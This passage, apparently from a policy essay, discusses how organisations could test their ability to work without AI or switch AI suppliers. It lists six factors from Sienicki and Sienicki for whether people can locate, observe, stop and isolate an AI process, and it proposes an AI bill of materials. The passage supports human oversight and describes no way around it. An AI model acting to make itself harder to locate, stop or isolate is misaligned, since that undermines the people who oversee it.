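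Such exercises probably make withdrawal look easier than it would be. Staff who know that AI will return on Monday can postpone difficult cases or ask colleagues who still have it for help. A hospital may have to use simulations, because a real exercise could harm patients. Even an imperfect measurement would be better than forecasts like those German industry made about losing Russian gas.

Changing supplier needs its own test. A company can run a sample of last month's work through a rival model and count how many results are good enough to use. It can't find out alone whether the rival could serve everyone who would switch to it, but a regulator could ask each bank which supplier it would turn to and compare the total demand for each supplier with that supplier's spare capacity.

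Sienicki and Sienicki list six things that determine whether people can intervene:

- whether they can locate the AI process
- whether they can observe what it is doing
- whether someone has the authority to stop it
- whether they can isolate it
- how much important work depends on it
- whether an independent fallback exists

They offer no scale for any of these, but most can be tested. For example, managers could run a drill to time how long it takes to find the person authorized to order a shutdown and then to carry it out.

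All of this requires knowing where the AI is. Smalley lists an AI "bill of materials", a record of the AI components in a product, among the House chairmen's twelve recommendations. Such a list could have helped Pentagon contractors when they had to search their software for Claude. Without one, an exercise might leave a hidden AI component running, and staff would appear to be managing without AI when they were still relying on it.
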